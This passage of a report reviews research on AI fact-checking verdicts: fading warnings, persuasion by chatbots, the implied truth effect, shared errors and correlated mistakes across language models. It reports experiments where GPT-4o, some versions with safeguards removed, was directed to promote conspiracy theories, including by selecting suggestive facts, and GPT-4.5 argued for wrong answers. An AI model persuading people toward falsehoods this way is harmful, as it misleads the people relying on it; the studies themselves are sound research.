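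At first the warnings worked well. Participants who saw the warning beforehand rated invented stories that suited their politics 1.28 points lower on a five-point scale than people who had not yet seen one. Two weeks later, with the warnings gone, most of this difference had disappeared and people again favoured falsehoods that suited their party. On average they judged 1.36 of the three invented stories to be true, although the researchers had told them all three were made up. By then everyone had seen some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show how much more an unwarned group would have believed.

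Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, followed people in the United States, France and South Africa through the 2024 Olympics. Before the Games, participants rated three true and three false posts about the event and learned after each rating whether the post was true. About three weeks later, they rated the same posts again, along with six new ones.

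The fact-checks had almost no effect on belief in false posts. On a six-point scale, the 606 participants rated false posts they had seen debunked only 0.07 points less accurate than false posts they had never seen, which was not a statistically significant difference. But they rated true posts they had seen confirmed 1.2 points more accurate than new true posts.

Wack and colleagues concluded that confirming a true claim has a much more durable effect than debunking a false one. Their comparison also includes the effect of familiarity, however, because people tend to believe claims they have met before. Let *f* be the rise in perceived accuracy that comes from having seen a post before, *w* the lasting fall from a "false" verdict, and *v* the lasting rise from a "true" one. The results then imply that

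*w* − *f* = 0.07 and *v* + *f* = 1.20

If familiarity with a post raises belief in it by 0.3 points, the "false" verdicts had a lasting effect of lowering belief by 0.37 points, which familiarity almost cancelled out, and the "true" verdicts had a lasting effect of raising it by 0.9 points. Assuming that familiarity raises belief in true and false posts equally, confirmation lasted better than debunking as long as that increase is below about 0.57 points.

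These results are partly reassuring about wrong rejections. If a correct "false" verdict loses its effect within weeks, a mistaken one may too. Wrong acceptances are more worrying, because a mistaken "true" verdict and familiarity would both increase belief in the claim. Neither experiment gave anyone a wrong verdict, so both inferences need testing.

How much fading helps also depends on when people act. Someone who is wrongly told at noon on election day that the polls have closed will not benefit from forgetting it a week later. Fading offers more protection for beliefs that matter only over months, such as a general impression of a politician, unless people keep seeing the same verdict.

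### The symmetry argument

Much of the case for AI fact-checking depends on its ability to change people's beliefs. That ability makes it harder to call verdicts mere advice, because if verdicts can correct false beliefs, mistaken ones may also create them.

The clearest evidence that a verdict can change belief comes from conversations with AI systems. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested conversations about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Talking to a model that argued against the participant's own conspiracy theory lowered belief in it by about 7 points out of 100, compared with a conversation about something irrelevant. Reading a list of facts was much less effective, leaving belief about 6 points higher than the debunking conversation did. AI systems can therefore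 reduce belief in a conspiracy theory even when it is too new for fact-checkers to have covered it thoroughly.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a model can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

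The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. The difference in size between the fall and the rise could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version produced similar results, a fall of 12.9 points and a rise of 11.9.

Some findings did show an advantage for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, but only 7% did when it argued for one. In the fourth, conversations arguing against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in support of it by 24 points, while conversations arguing for one produced much smaller increases or none. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. That would slow the spread of an AI system's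 mistakes, but the person who had the conversation would still be misinformed.

The models in these experiments were instructed to persuade, whereas an ordinary arbiter is meant to judge correctly. In one experiment closer to an arbiter's situation, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. Its arguments for conspiracy theories then raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against them remained about as effective as before. Sometimes the model began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories even without this instruction, and people who talked to it believed them less afterward.

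An instruction to be accurate works only when the model can tell which claims are true, so it offers little protection when the model mistakes a false claim for a true one. Accurate details can also support a false conclusion. Under the instruction, GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

### When chance decides whether the AI is right

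Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, randomised whether the AI system was right. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, GPT-4.5, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. On the fifth of these, the adviser always disagreed with the student, and chance determined which of them was right.

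The adviser persuaded students 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, which is not a significant difference. The students' accuracy on this question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, while their average confidence in their answers rose from 21% to 76%.

Students learned the correct answer after each of the first four conversations, so they could see how often the adviser had been right. On the fifth question, an adviser that had been right every time persuaded 95% of students, and one that had been wrong every time still persuaded 61%. By comparison, roughly 40% might have switched by chance because they were so unsure to begin with.

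Feedback therefore helped students judge the adviser, though not enough. In the experiments without feedback, a good track record made no reliable difference, and students followed the consistently wrong adviser 48% of the time. Someone who asks Grok about a rumour often never finds out whether the answer was right, and is then in a similar position to the students without feedback.

The design probably exaggerates how easily people follow a wrong verdict in daily life, because Jones and colleagues deliberately chose a final question that each student was unsure about, and the model was trying to persuade. Across the experiments, true answers had an advantage when people were already very confident. But people who ask "is this true?" are often unsure, and unsure people have the least knowledge to test the verdict against.

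Even perfect symmetry would not make AI verdicts harmful on balance. Let *a* be the arbiter's accuracy, *d* the average movement towards the truth after a right verdict, and *e* the average movement away from it after a wrong one. Then

average movement towards the truth = *ad* − (1 − *a*)*e*

If readers follow right and wrong verdicts equally, *e* equals *d* and the average improvement in belief is (2*a* − 1)*d*. Any arbiter that is right more than half the time therefore improves beliefs. One that is right 90% of the time delivers 80% of the benefit of a perfect arbiter, and one that is right 73% of the time, the rough estimate for Grok on contested posts, delivers 46%. The benefit is larger when readers partly resist mistakes, as they did when chatbots called false headlines true.

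This is a good argument for having AI verdicts, but it does not make them low-stakes. The average gives equal weight to every claim, and a correct verdict about a football statistic does not help someone who has wrongly dismissed a warning about their tap water. Accuracy also matters more as verdicts become more persuasive, because doubling both *d* and *e* in the formula doubles the damage from each mistake along with the total benefit.

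### Whether evidence protects readers

Readers might resist more mistakes if they could see the evidence behind a verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to review an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. Two documents the system had used were available on the same screen. For each claim, participants could use the system's verdict or say that more research was needed.

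Participants followed 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, which is much better than following the system blindly. 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Participants who saw only a verdict and a certainty score were as good at spotting mistakes as those who also read a plain-language explanation.

The experiment does not prove that the documents made the difference, because every participant had access to them. The right and wrong verdicts also concerned different claims, and with only eight claims, some of the gap may reflect how easy each one was to judge. Unlike someone scrolling through replies on X, participants had up to five minutes per claim and the researchers' assurance that the documents were reasonably reliable.

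Citations alone seem to offer less protection. He and colleagues' chatbots usually cited at least three sources, and readers could see a summary of each by hovering over it, but wrong verdicts still changed readers' trust in the headlines. A persuasive explanation may also discourage checking. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 83% of people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one.

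On social media, readers usually have to follow a link to see any evidence. Warren and colleagues cite studies in which people did so only 10% to 28% of the time. In Wack and Warren's data, only three in ten of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Even if all those answers had working links and 28% of readers opened them, only about 8% of readers would see the evidence. The rest would have to spot a wrong verdict using only Grok's explanation and what they already knew.

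## How verdicts change belief in claims left unjudged

Most of what people read carries no verdict, but verdicts on other claims can still change whether people believe it. This conflicts with the third premise of the low-stakes view, that any harm from a verdict is limited to the claim the arbiter judged. Someone who sees warnings on some posts may assume that a fact-checker has looked at the others and found nothing wrong with them. Researchers call the resulting rise in belief in unlabelled claims the implied truth effect. Even a correct warning on one false post may make another false post more credible if that one has no warning.

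### What a missing warning tells a reader

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) showed that even a perfectly rational reader would make this inference. It uses Bayes' rule, which gives the belief a person should hold after seeing new evidence. Let *t* be the reader's initial belief that a headline is true, *k* the share of headlines they think fact-checkers have examined, and *e* the share of examined headlines they think fact-checkers get wrong.

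A true headline escapes a warning unless fact-checkers examined it and made a mistake, so it appears without one with probability 1 − *ke*. A false headline escapes if nobody examined it or if the fact-checkers missed the problem, which has probability 1 − *k*(1 − *e*). Bayes' rule then gives

belief after seeing no warning = *t*(1 − *ke*) / [*t*(1 − *ke*) + (1 − *t*)(1 − *k*(1 − *e*))]

Suppose a reader starts out thinking a headline has a 50% chance of being true, thinks fact-checkers examine 75% of headlines, and expects them to be wrong 10% of the time. The reader should expect 92.5% of true headlines and 32.5% of false ones to appear without a warning. Their belief in a headline rises to 74% if it has no warning and falls to 10% if it has one.

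Belief in unlabelled headlines rises whenever the reader thinks fact-checkers examine at least some headlines and are right more often than wrong. The size of the rise depends on how strongly the reader already believed the headline. A reader who was already 95% sure moves only to 98%, so the effect matters most for claims people are undecided about.

If the reader is right about coverage, they are better informed on average despite this rise in belief. In the example, 67.5% of false headlines would carry a warning, and the reader would give them a 10% chance of being true. The other 32.5% would carry no warning, and belief in them would rise from 50% to 74%. Average belief in false headlines would still fall from 50% to 31%, and average belief in true ones would rise to 69%.

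Net harm requires a reader who overestimates coverage. Suppose warnings reach only 3% of false headlines, which is the share that crowd-written notes on Instagram covered in the comparison by Mantzarlis, while the reader still assumes that fact-checkers examine 75%. Average belief in false headlines is then

0.03 × 10% + 0.97 × 74% ≈ 72%

The warnings raised average belief in falsehoods by 22 points. Belief in true headlines also rose, to about 74%, so the reader's discernment improved slightly, from zero to about 2 points. Here again, a large rise in acceptance of false headlines doesn't show up in a single score. If the reader had known the true coverage, a missing warning would have raised their belief by less than one point.

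### Warnings on some headlines but not others

Pennycook and colleagues tested the prediction in two experiments. In the first, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines in the summer of 2017. One group saw no warnings. The other group saw half of the false headlines labeled "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", a warning that Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election.

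The warnings lowered the accuracy ratings of headlines that carried them by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of headlines without a warning rose by 1.1 points (95% confidence interval about 0.5 to 1.8), and the rise was about equal for true and false headlines. Of the participants asked what a missing warning meant, 21.5% replied that fact-checkers had checked and verified the headline.

Both effects were small, perhaps because many participants overlooked the label or didn't understand it. The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture, which was harder to miss. In February 2019, 1,568 Americans who sometimes shared political content online saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said whether they would consider sharing each one. One group saw the stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. Another group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on three-quarters of the true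 ones. The table shows the percentage of headlines people would consider sharing.

| | No labels | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline labelled "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headline without a label | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headline without a label | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True headline labelled "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |

When people saw only "FALSE" labels, they became more willing to share false headlines that had no label. Adding "TRUE" labels removed this effect. The model predicts this, because if fact-checkers label everything they examine, a missing label means only that nobody has examined the headline. Participants' explanations were consistent with this, since 38.3% of those who saw only "FALSE" labels thought that fact-checkers had verified the unlabelled headlines, compared with 16.0% of those who saw both kinds.

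The model does not explain why sharing of unlabelled headlines then fell below its level in the group with no labels, by 5.7 points for true headlines. Once some stories are labelled true, a true story without a label may look doubtful, or people may worry about what their friends will think if they share it. So labelling true claims can also make people less likely to share true claims left unjudged.

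The increases in both experiments were also much smaller than the 24-point rise in the worked example. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the experiments measured ratings and willingness to share rather than stated probabilities. But many participants said they assumed unlabelled headlines hadn't been checked, and the Bayesian reader is probably an extreme case.

### How much coverage warnings need

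Pennycook and colleagues told participants in the second experiment that the fact-checking website Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. Warnings appeared on three-quarters of the false headlines, so participants' beliefs about coverage could be roughly right. The warnings did far more good than harm in this experiment, as willingness to share false headlines fell from 29.8% to 21.1%, averaged over labelled and unlabelled ones.

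The balance would be different on a platform where warnings are rare. Each warning lowered sharing of a false headline by 13.7 points, and each false headline without one gained 6.4 points. A back-of-the-envelope calculation, which does not appear in the study itself, gives the coverage at which the two effects cancel out:

6.4 / (13.7 + 6.4) ≈ 32%

If warnings reach less than about 32% of false headlines, people share more of them overall than they would with no warnings. Pennycook and colleagues put the threshold at one-third. If warnings reach 3%, people would consider sharing 35.6% of all false headlines, up from 29.8% with no warnings.

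This calculation assumes that unlabelled headlines gain the same 6.4 points however rare warnings become. That is doubtful, because the participants had just heard that coverage was 75%. People who rarely see a warning may stop expecting one, and Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be smaller when people think most headlines go unchecked. The calculation also assumes that every headline has the same audience and that survey answers predict what people would share.

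A leaked email from 2017 indicated that Facebook took more than three days to label a story "disputed" after fact-checkers had disputed it. Until a false story gets its label, warnings on other stories may make it seem more believable.

The break-even point also leaves out true headlines, whose sharing rose by 3.6 points when they appeared unlabelled beside warned ones. On the same assumptions, warnings would widen the gap between sharing of true and false headlines at any coverage above about 14%. At coverage between 14% and 32%, people would share more falsehoods in total, but sharing of true headlines would rise by more. That may be acceptable if the falsehoods are celebrity gossip and unacceptable if they are advice to stop taking insulin.

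### Later and independent tests

An independent experiment by Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News*, did not settle whether labelling some false headlines makes people believe unlabelled ones more. They showed nine headlines, six of them false, and labelled four of the false ones. The sample of 2,994 people included some who saw no headlines. Belief in the unlabelled false headlines rose by 0.02 points on a four-point scale when the label read "Disputed", and by 0.04 points when it read "Rated false".

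Neither rise was statistically significant. But the effect in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment is about 0.03 points on the same scale, and Clayton and colleagues note that their own experiment wasn't precise enough to detect an effect that small. Their result is compatible with no implied truth effect, one of the expected size, or a considerably larger one.

Their direct warning effects were much larger than those in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, so the break-even point is different. The table shows the same calculation for all four comparisons.

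| Experiment and label | Effect on labelled false headlines | Effect on unlabelled headlines | Break-even coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, "Disputed" (accuracy, 100-point scale) | −3.2 | +1.1 | 26% |
| Pennycook and colleagues, "FALSE" (percentage willing to share) | −13.7 | +6.4 | 32% |
| Clayton and colleagues, "Disputed" (accuracy, four-point scale) | −0.24 | +0.02 | 8% |
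| Clayton and colleagues, "Rated false" (accuracy, four-point scale) | −0.34 | +0.04 | 11% |

The break-even point is therefore very uncertain. If the true effects on unlabelled headlines were at the upper ends of Clayton and colleagues' confidence intervals, both break-even points would be close to 32%. If those effects were zero, there would be no break-even point, and warnings would reduce belief in falsehoods at any coverage.

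Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, found no spillover. In March 2021 they showed nine Facebook posts about COVID-19 to 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Six of the posts were false, and some participants saw four of those six with a comment from another user correcting the claim. The corrections had no significant effect on belief in the two uncorrected false posts or the true ones, or on willingness to share them. The estimated effect on belief in the uncorrected false posts was slightly positive when the comments had no link to a fact-check and slightly negative when they did.

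The failure to detect spillover is weaker evidence against the implied truth effect than it looks. The corrections themselves lowered belief by only 0.01 to 0.16 points on a four-point scale, and often not significantly. If spillover is about a third as large as the direct effect, as Pennycook and colleagues found, it would have been too small to detect. The model also predicts little spillover from users' comments, because readers don't expect strangers to check every post on Facebook, so the lack of a critical comment is little evidence that a post is true. A label from the platform, or from an AI system known to scan posts automatically, gives readers more reason to think that the unlabeled posts were checked too.

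### Labels on AI-made images

More recent experiments have tested labels that tell people a picture was made by an AI system. Researchers can use these labels to test whether readers draw conclusions from a missing label, although the labels don't judge truth, since both true and false stories can use AI-made pictures or genuine photographs.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Twelve posts had AI-made images and twelve had human-made ones. In each group, six posts made true claims and six made false ones, so correctly labeling an image as AI-made gave no information about whether the post's claim was true.

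Participants relied on the labels anyway. They were less likely than people who saw no labels to believe posts with AI-made images, whether the claims were true or false. They were also more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, which usually had no label. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their average sensitivity, a measure on which zero means guessing, fell from 0.47 to 0.41, a barely statistically significant difference.

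One group saw wrong labels on a third of the posts, with some AI-made images left unlabeled and some human-made images wrongly labeled. People in this group still relied on the labels and did not seem able to tell that the labels were unreliable. In this group, 72% said they had noticed AI-made images without a label, compared with 67% in the group where every label was correct.

The researchers had described the task as identifying posts with false claims, which may have encouraged participants to treat any label as a hint about truth. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the increase in belief in false posts with human-made images. Participants may have expected the platform to label every false claim, or the labels may have drawn their attention towards AI-made images and away from older tricks, such as using a real photograph out of context.

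Other studies have tested whether the absence of a label makes a picture seem more authentic. In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, showed 12 Instagram-style posts to 877 people in Germany. Six posts contained AI-made or AI-altered images. Two of the three groups saw a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading", on three of these six, chosen at random. The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the images that carried them by about 0.27 standard deviations. Unlabelled images gained about a fifth as much. Some of the unlabelled images were real photographs, so part of this gain made people's beliefs more accurate.

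*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar result. In two experiments with 11,044 people, labelling only some AI-made images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. But *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of the effect for political images. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found no significant effect of AI labels on unlabelled headlines in either of its studies.

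These results are easier to reconcile if readers mainly use a missing label to judge what the label describes. A missing "AI-generated" label is direct evidence that a picture is real, but concluding that the accompanying story is true requires a further inference. Participants made that inference in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues but apparently not in the studies of headlines. If so, "false" labels should produce a stronger implied truth effect than labels about AI, because they are about truth. Differences between images and text could also explain the pattern, and none of these experiments tested the explanations against each other.

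### When warnings make people doubt true claims

Warnings could also have the opposite effect and make people suspicious of everything. Clayton and colleagues tested this by showing some participants a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on one from Facebook, before any headlines. Among people who saw no labels on individual headlines, the warning lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points on the four-point scale and belief in true ones by 0.12 points. Labels on particular headlines did not lower belief in true ones. The drop in belief in true headlines therefore seems to come from warning people without identifying which headlines are misleading.

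Wack and Warren cite a similar finding by Hoes and colleagues, whose survey experiments tested fact-checks, media literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation. All three reduced belief in false information, but also in factual information.

A label on a single article may not have such wide effects. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. Half of them saw a line at the end attributing the article to ChatGPT. The label lowered the article's rated accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale but had no significant effect on general concern about misinformation. Each person read only one article, so the study can't show how a feed full of such labels would affect them.

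It matters which of these effects is stronger, because people already tend to err on the side of doubt. Wack and Warren cite Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis of 67 articles, which found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. An implied truth effect may partly correct this bias. If 5% of the posts in a feed are false, and belief in each unlabelled post rises by one point, belief rises in 19 true posts for every false one. If half the posts are false and few carry warnings, it rises in nearly as many false posts as true ones.

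But a missing warning has the most influence on belief in disputed posts, which are more often false. Its effect on disputed claims could therefore be harmful even if its average effect across a feed is harmless.

### AI that answers on request

The labelling systems in these experiments marked only some claims, whereas a chatbot responds to whatever a user asks about and can say "true" as well as "false". If Grok tells someone that one post is false but gives no verdict on the next, that means only that they haven't asked about it. This situation resembles the condition with both "TRUE" and "FALSE" labels, in which the implied truth effect disappeared.

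Data that Wack and Warren published in October 2026 support the comparison. They used a 10% random sample of replies that addressed Grok with phrases such as "is this true". Their main sample covers posts that began a thread and were still online in August. Grok gave a "true" or "false" verdict on 19,042 of these posts and judged 51.4% of them true.

That share varies little by topic or counting method. It ranges from 49% for posts about religion and identity to 58% for posts about science and climate. Leaving out requests that look like jokes or taunts raises the overall share to 53.2%. Counting each request separately lowers it to 46.9%, because posts that Grok judged false attracted more requests. Wack and Warren adjusted this last figure using Perplexity's judgements of a sample of posts and got 50.2%, with a 95% interval of 46.3% to 54.3%.

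All these figures depend on AI verdicts, and Grok and Perplexity may make some of the same mistakes. About 11.5% of the posts had disappeared by the time the data were collected. If people delete false posts more often than true ones, the share of doubted posts that were true is lower than measured. Even so, there is little doubt that Grok often confirms posts as well as rejecting them.

The public seems to know this. Wack and Warren had a polling company ask 1,000 American adults how often Grok answers "true" when people ask it to check a claim, and the median answer was in the 45% to 54% range. People who expect an arbiter to confirm about half of the claims it judges have little reason to take the lack of a verdict as a sign that a claim is true.

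Community Notes gives readers much more reason to do so, because X never displays notes that vouch for a post, even if raters rate them highly. On the posts in the sample, raters marked notes "Helpful" more often when they vouched for a post (60.6%) than when they criticised one (50.0%). X stopped giving vouching notes a status in March 2022, after raters often said that the posts didn't need a note. It later restored some statuses for them, but not the one required for display. According to its documentation, X plans to change this.

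For now, the only sign of approval is the absence of a note, which is almost no evidence that a post is true. Overall, 3.3% of the doubted posts received a displayed note, compared with 7.0% of those Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. If Grok's verdicts were right, a reader who knew these figures and thought a post 50% likely to be true should raise that to about 51% on seeing no note. When someone first asked Grok about a post, the absence of a note was even weaker evidence, because only 55 of the 29,294 posts (0.2%) already had a displayed note.

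Weighting posts by likes raises the coverage of displayed notes somewhat, to 11.1% of the posts that Grok judged false. That is about the same as the higher break-even point from Clayton and colleagues and well below both of those from Pennycook and colleagues. If readers respond to missing notes as participants in the second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues did to missing labels, Community Notes would increase total sharing of the falsehoods that people ask about. But they may well not, since nobody has told them that volunteers check 75% of posts. Wack and Warren did not measure what readers infer from a missing note, or whether Grok's answers change what they believe.

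Professional fact-checkers also rarely confirm claims. Among 26 organisations with at least 500 published checks, the median share of "true" verdicts was 1.1%. The exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, and 73.7% of its verdicts were "true". Other people choose the claims that Grok and Wisconsin Watch judge. The contrast suggests that the absence of a verdict misleads readers mainly when a system looks for falsehoods, whether humans or machines run it. AI-written Community Notes are part of such a system.

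Even a chatbot that answers only on request may affect belief in claims it leaves unjudged, because a post can make several claims and the reply may deal with only one. In 89.8% of the answered requests that Wack and Warren studied, the dispute was about whether a claim was true, while only 5% concerned whether a picture or video was authentic. If a post combines a correct statement about a flood with a photograph of a different flood, and Grok confirms the statement without mentioning the picture, a reader may take the answer as approval of both. Participants in the study of AI labels similarly treated a label on a picture as a judgement about the claim beside it. Nobody has yet tested whether readers do the same with chatbots' answers.

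Silence can also be ambiguous when a user asks for a verdict and gets no reply. X now limits Grok's answers to paying subscribers at times of high demand, though it did not when Wack and Warren's requests were posted. Someone who doesn't know about this limit could mistake a missing reply for an abstention, and readers sometimes change their beliefs in response to abstentions too.

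## What happens when many people rely on one arbiter

The fourth premise of the low-stakes view is that errors are scattered and cancel out. Suppose a million people want to know whether a rumour is true, and each has a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer. If they ask separate sources whose errors are independent, about 50,000 people will get a wrong answer, give or take a few hundred. If they all ask one arbiter and believe it, there is a 5% chance that all of them get a wrong answer and a 95% chance that none do. The average number of people with a wrong answer is 50,000 in both cases, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is a thousand times as large when everyone relies on one arbiter.

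Whether the spread matters depends on how the harm grows with the number of people who believe the wrong answer.

| Effect of a wrong answer | Scattered errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Each person wastes $10 | $500,000 every time | $10 million 5% of the time ($500,000 on average) |
| A bank fails if 100,000 customers withdraw their money | Practically never fails | Fails 5% of the time |
| A hotline jams if 20,000 people call | Jams every time | Jams 5% of the time |

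When harm adds up, as in the first row, sharing an error makes no difference on average. When harm has a threshold, sharing makes things worse if scattered errors would stay below it, as with the bank, and better if they would cross it anyway, as with the hotline. Votes also have thresholds. A false rumour that makes 5% of voters switch sides can overturn a lead of up to ten percentage points, but an error that every voter shared could overturn any lead.

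Not all real readers believe a verdict. In the ChatGPT experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, a wrong "false" verdict changed the minds of about one reader in eight. At that rate, a shared error would mislead 125,000 of the million people, still enough to bring down the bank.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which AI models traded one asset alongside traders who placed random orders. When the models had accurate information about the asset's value, replacing random traders with models kept the price closer to that value. The researchers then gave every model the same commentary, which claimed that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with random traders alone. This is an extreme case, because the commentary was unanimous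 and told the models to trade on the lower estimate. But it shows that the same agreement among models that can steady a market can also destabilise it when their information is wrong.

### How a better judge can make a group worse

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote can be much more reliable than the individual voters. Suppose 101 people must decide whether a claim is true, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

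Σ (from *k* = 51 to 101) C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*) ≈ 98%

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 101. Now suppose that everyone copies an arbiter that is right 90% of the time. Each person has become much more accurate, but the majority is now wrong 10% of the time instead of 2%. When people judged separately, their mistakes rarely coincided often enough to outvote the correct answers. When the arbiter makes a mistake, the vote for the wrong answer is unanimous.

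The effect depends on how many people copy the arbiter. The table assumes the rest judge for themselves and are right 60% of the time.

| People who copy the arbiter | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 5 | 99% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 21 | 93% |
| 51 or more | 90% |

A few people copying the arbiter helps slightly, because it adds a more accurate opinion that the others can still outvote. When more than about one person in ten copies, copying makes the group less accurate. Once a majority copies, nobody else's judgement affects the result.

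The example depends heavily on people judging independently. Correlation measures how closely two people's errors go together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. If the 101 people's errors have an average correlation of just 0.02, their majority is right only about 88% of the time, which is worse than the arbiter. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.1, the majority would be right about 73% of the time, and copying the arbiter would be a large improvement.

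The example also assumes that people are right more often than not. If a claim is misleading enough that each person is right only 45% of the time, the majority of a group judging independently is right 16% of the time. Many decisions about truth also involve no vote. Someone deciding whether to drink the tap water needs the best available answer, and it doesn't help them if 100 strangers make their mistakes independently.

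A shared arbiter is therefore most likely to make a group worse when the members have separate sources of knowledge and some procedure combines their judgements. Community Notes uses such a procedure, which relies on agreement among raters who usually disagree. If the raters all asked Grok before voting, their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem in hiring. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed what they called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In their model, as *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) describes it, several firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can follow either a shared algorithm or its own human adviser, and the algorithm is more accurate than any of the advisers.

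*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises the result that the firms can end up worse off overall when they all adopt the algorithm, even though it beats every alternative available to each of them. If the firms choose in turn and the second uses the same ranking as the first, it takes the next name on the list, and a mistake in the list can hurt both. A separate adviser would give the second firm a fresh opinion of the remaining candidates, but a firm that cares only about its own hire may still prefer the algorithm. The people in the voting example face the same conflict, since each becomes more accurate by copying the arbiter.

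Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that this loss can happen, but not how large it is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* found that the best possible set of hires is worth at most twice what the firms achieve when each acts in its own interest. The proof assumes, roughly, that a ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. The paper calls this result reassuring, but under this bound the firms could still lose up to half of the possible value.

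Monoculture also affects who bears the mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen LLM to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of this was error. But applicants whom every model wrongly ranks low have no other firm that will interview them. A witness whose true account every chatbot calls false would be in a similar position.

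### Whether several AI systems restore independence

Someone who doubts one chatbot can ask two more and follow the majority, but correlated errors reduce the benefit. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure the loss with a standard formula for the effective number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges count as three if *r* is 0 and as one if *r* is 1.

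Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the questions already had known outcomes. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, so the effective number is

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

Three human forecasters with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 would be equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5 independent ones. Adding more models would hardly help, because the effective number of independent models cannot exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.77, even a thousand models would be equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones.

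Spiro's error correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how much bias the models share. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors only because neither could predict the outcomes, so some of the correlation reflects how hard the questions were. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training, but excluding the questions where this seemed likely barely changed the correlation (0.78).

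Newer models also share many errors on questions with known answers. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right between 91% and 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote of three judges with 92% accuracy and independent errors would be right about 98% of the time. The majority vote of these three models was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one model alone.

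Kim and colleagues found the same pattern across many more models. In their comparison of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of the ones that remain.

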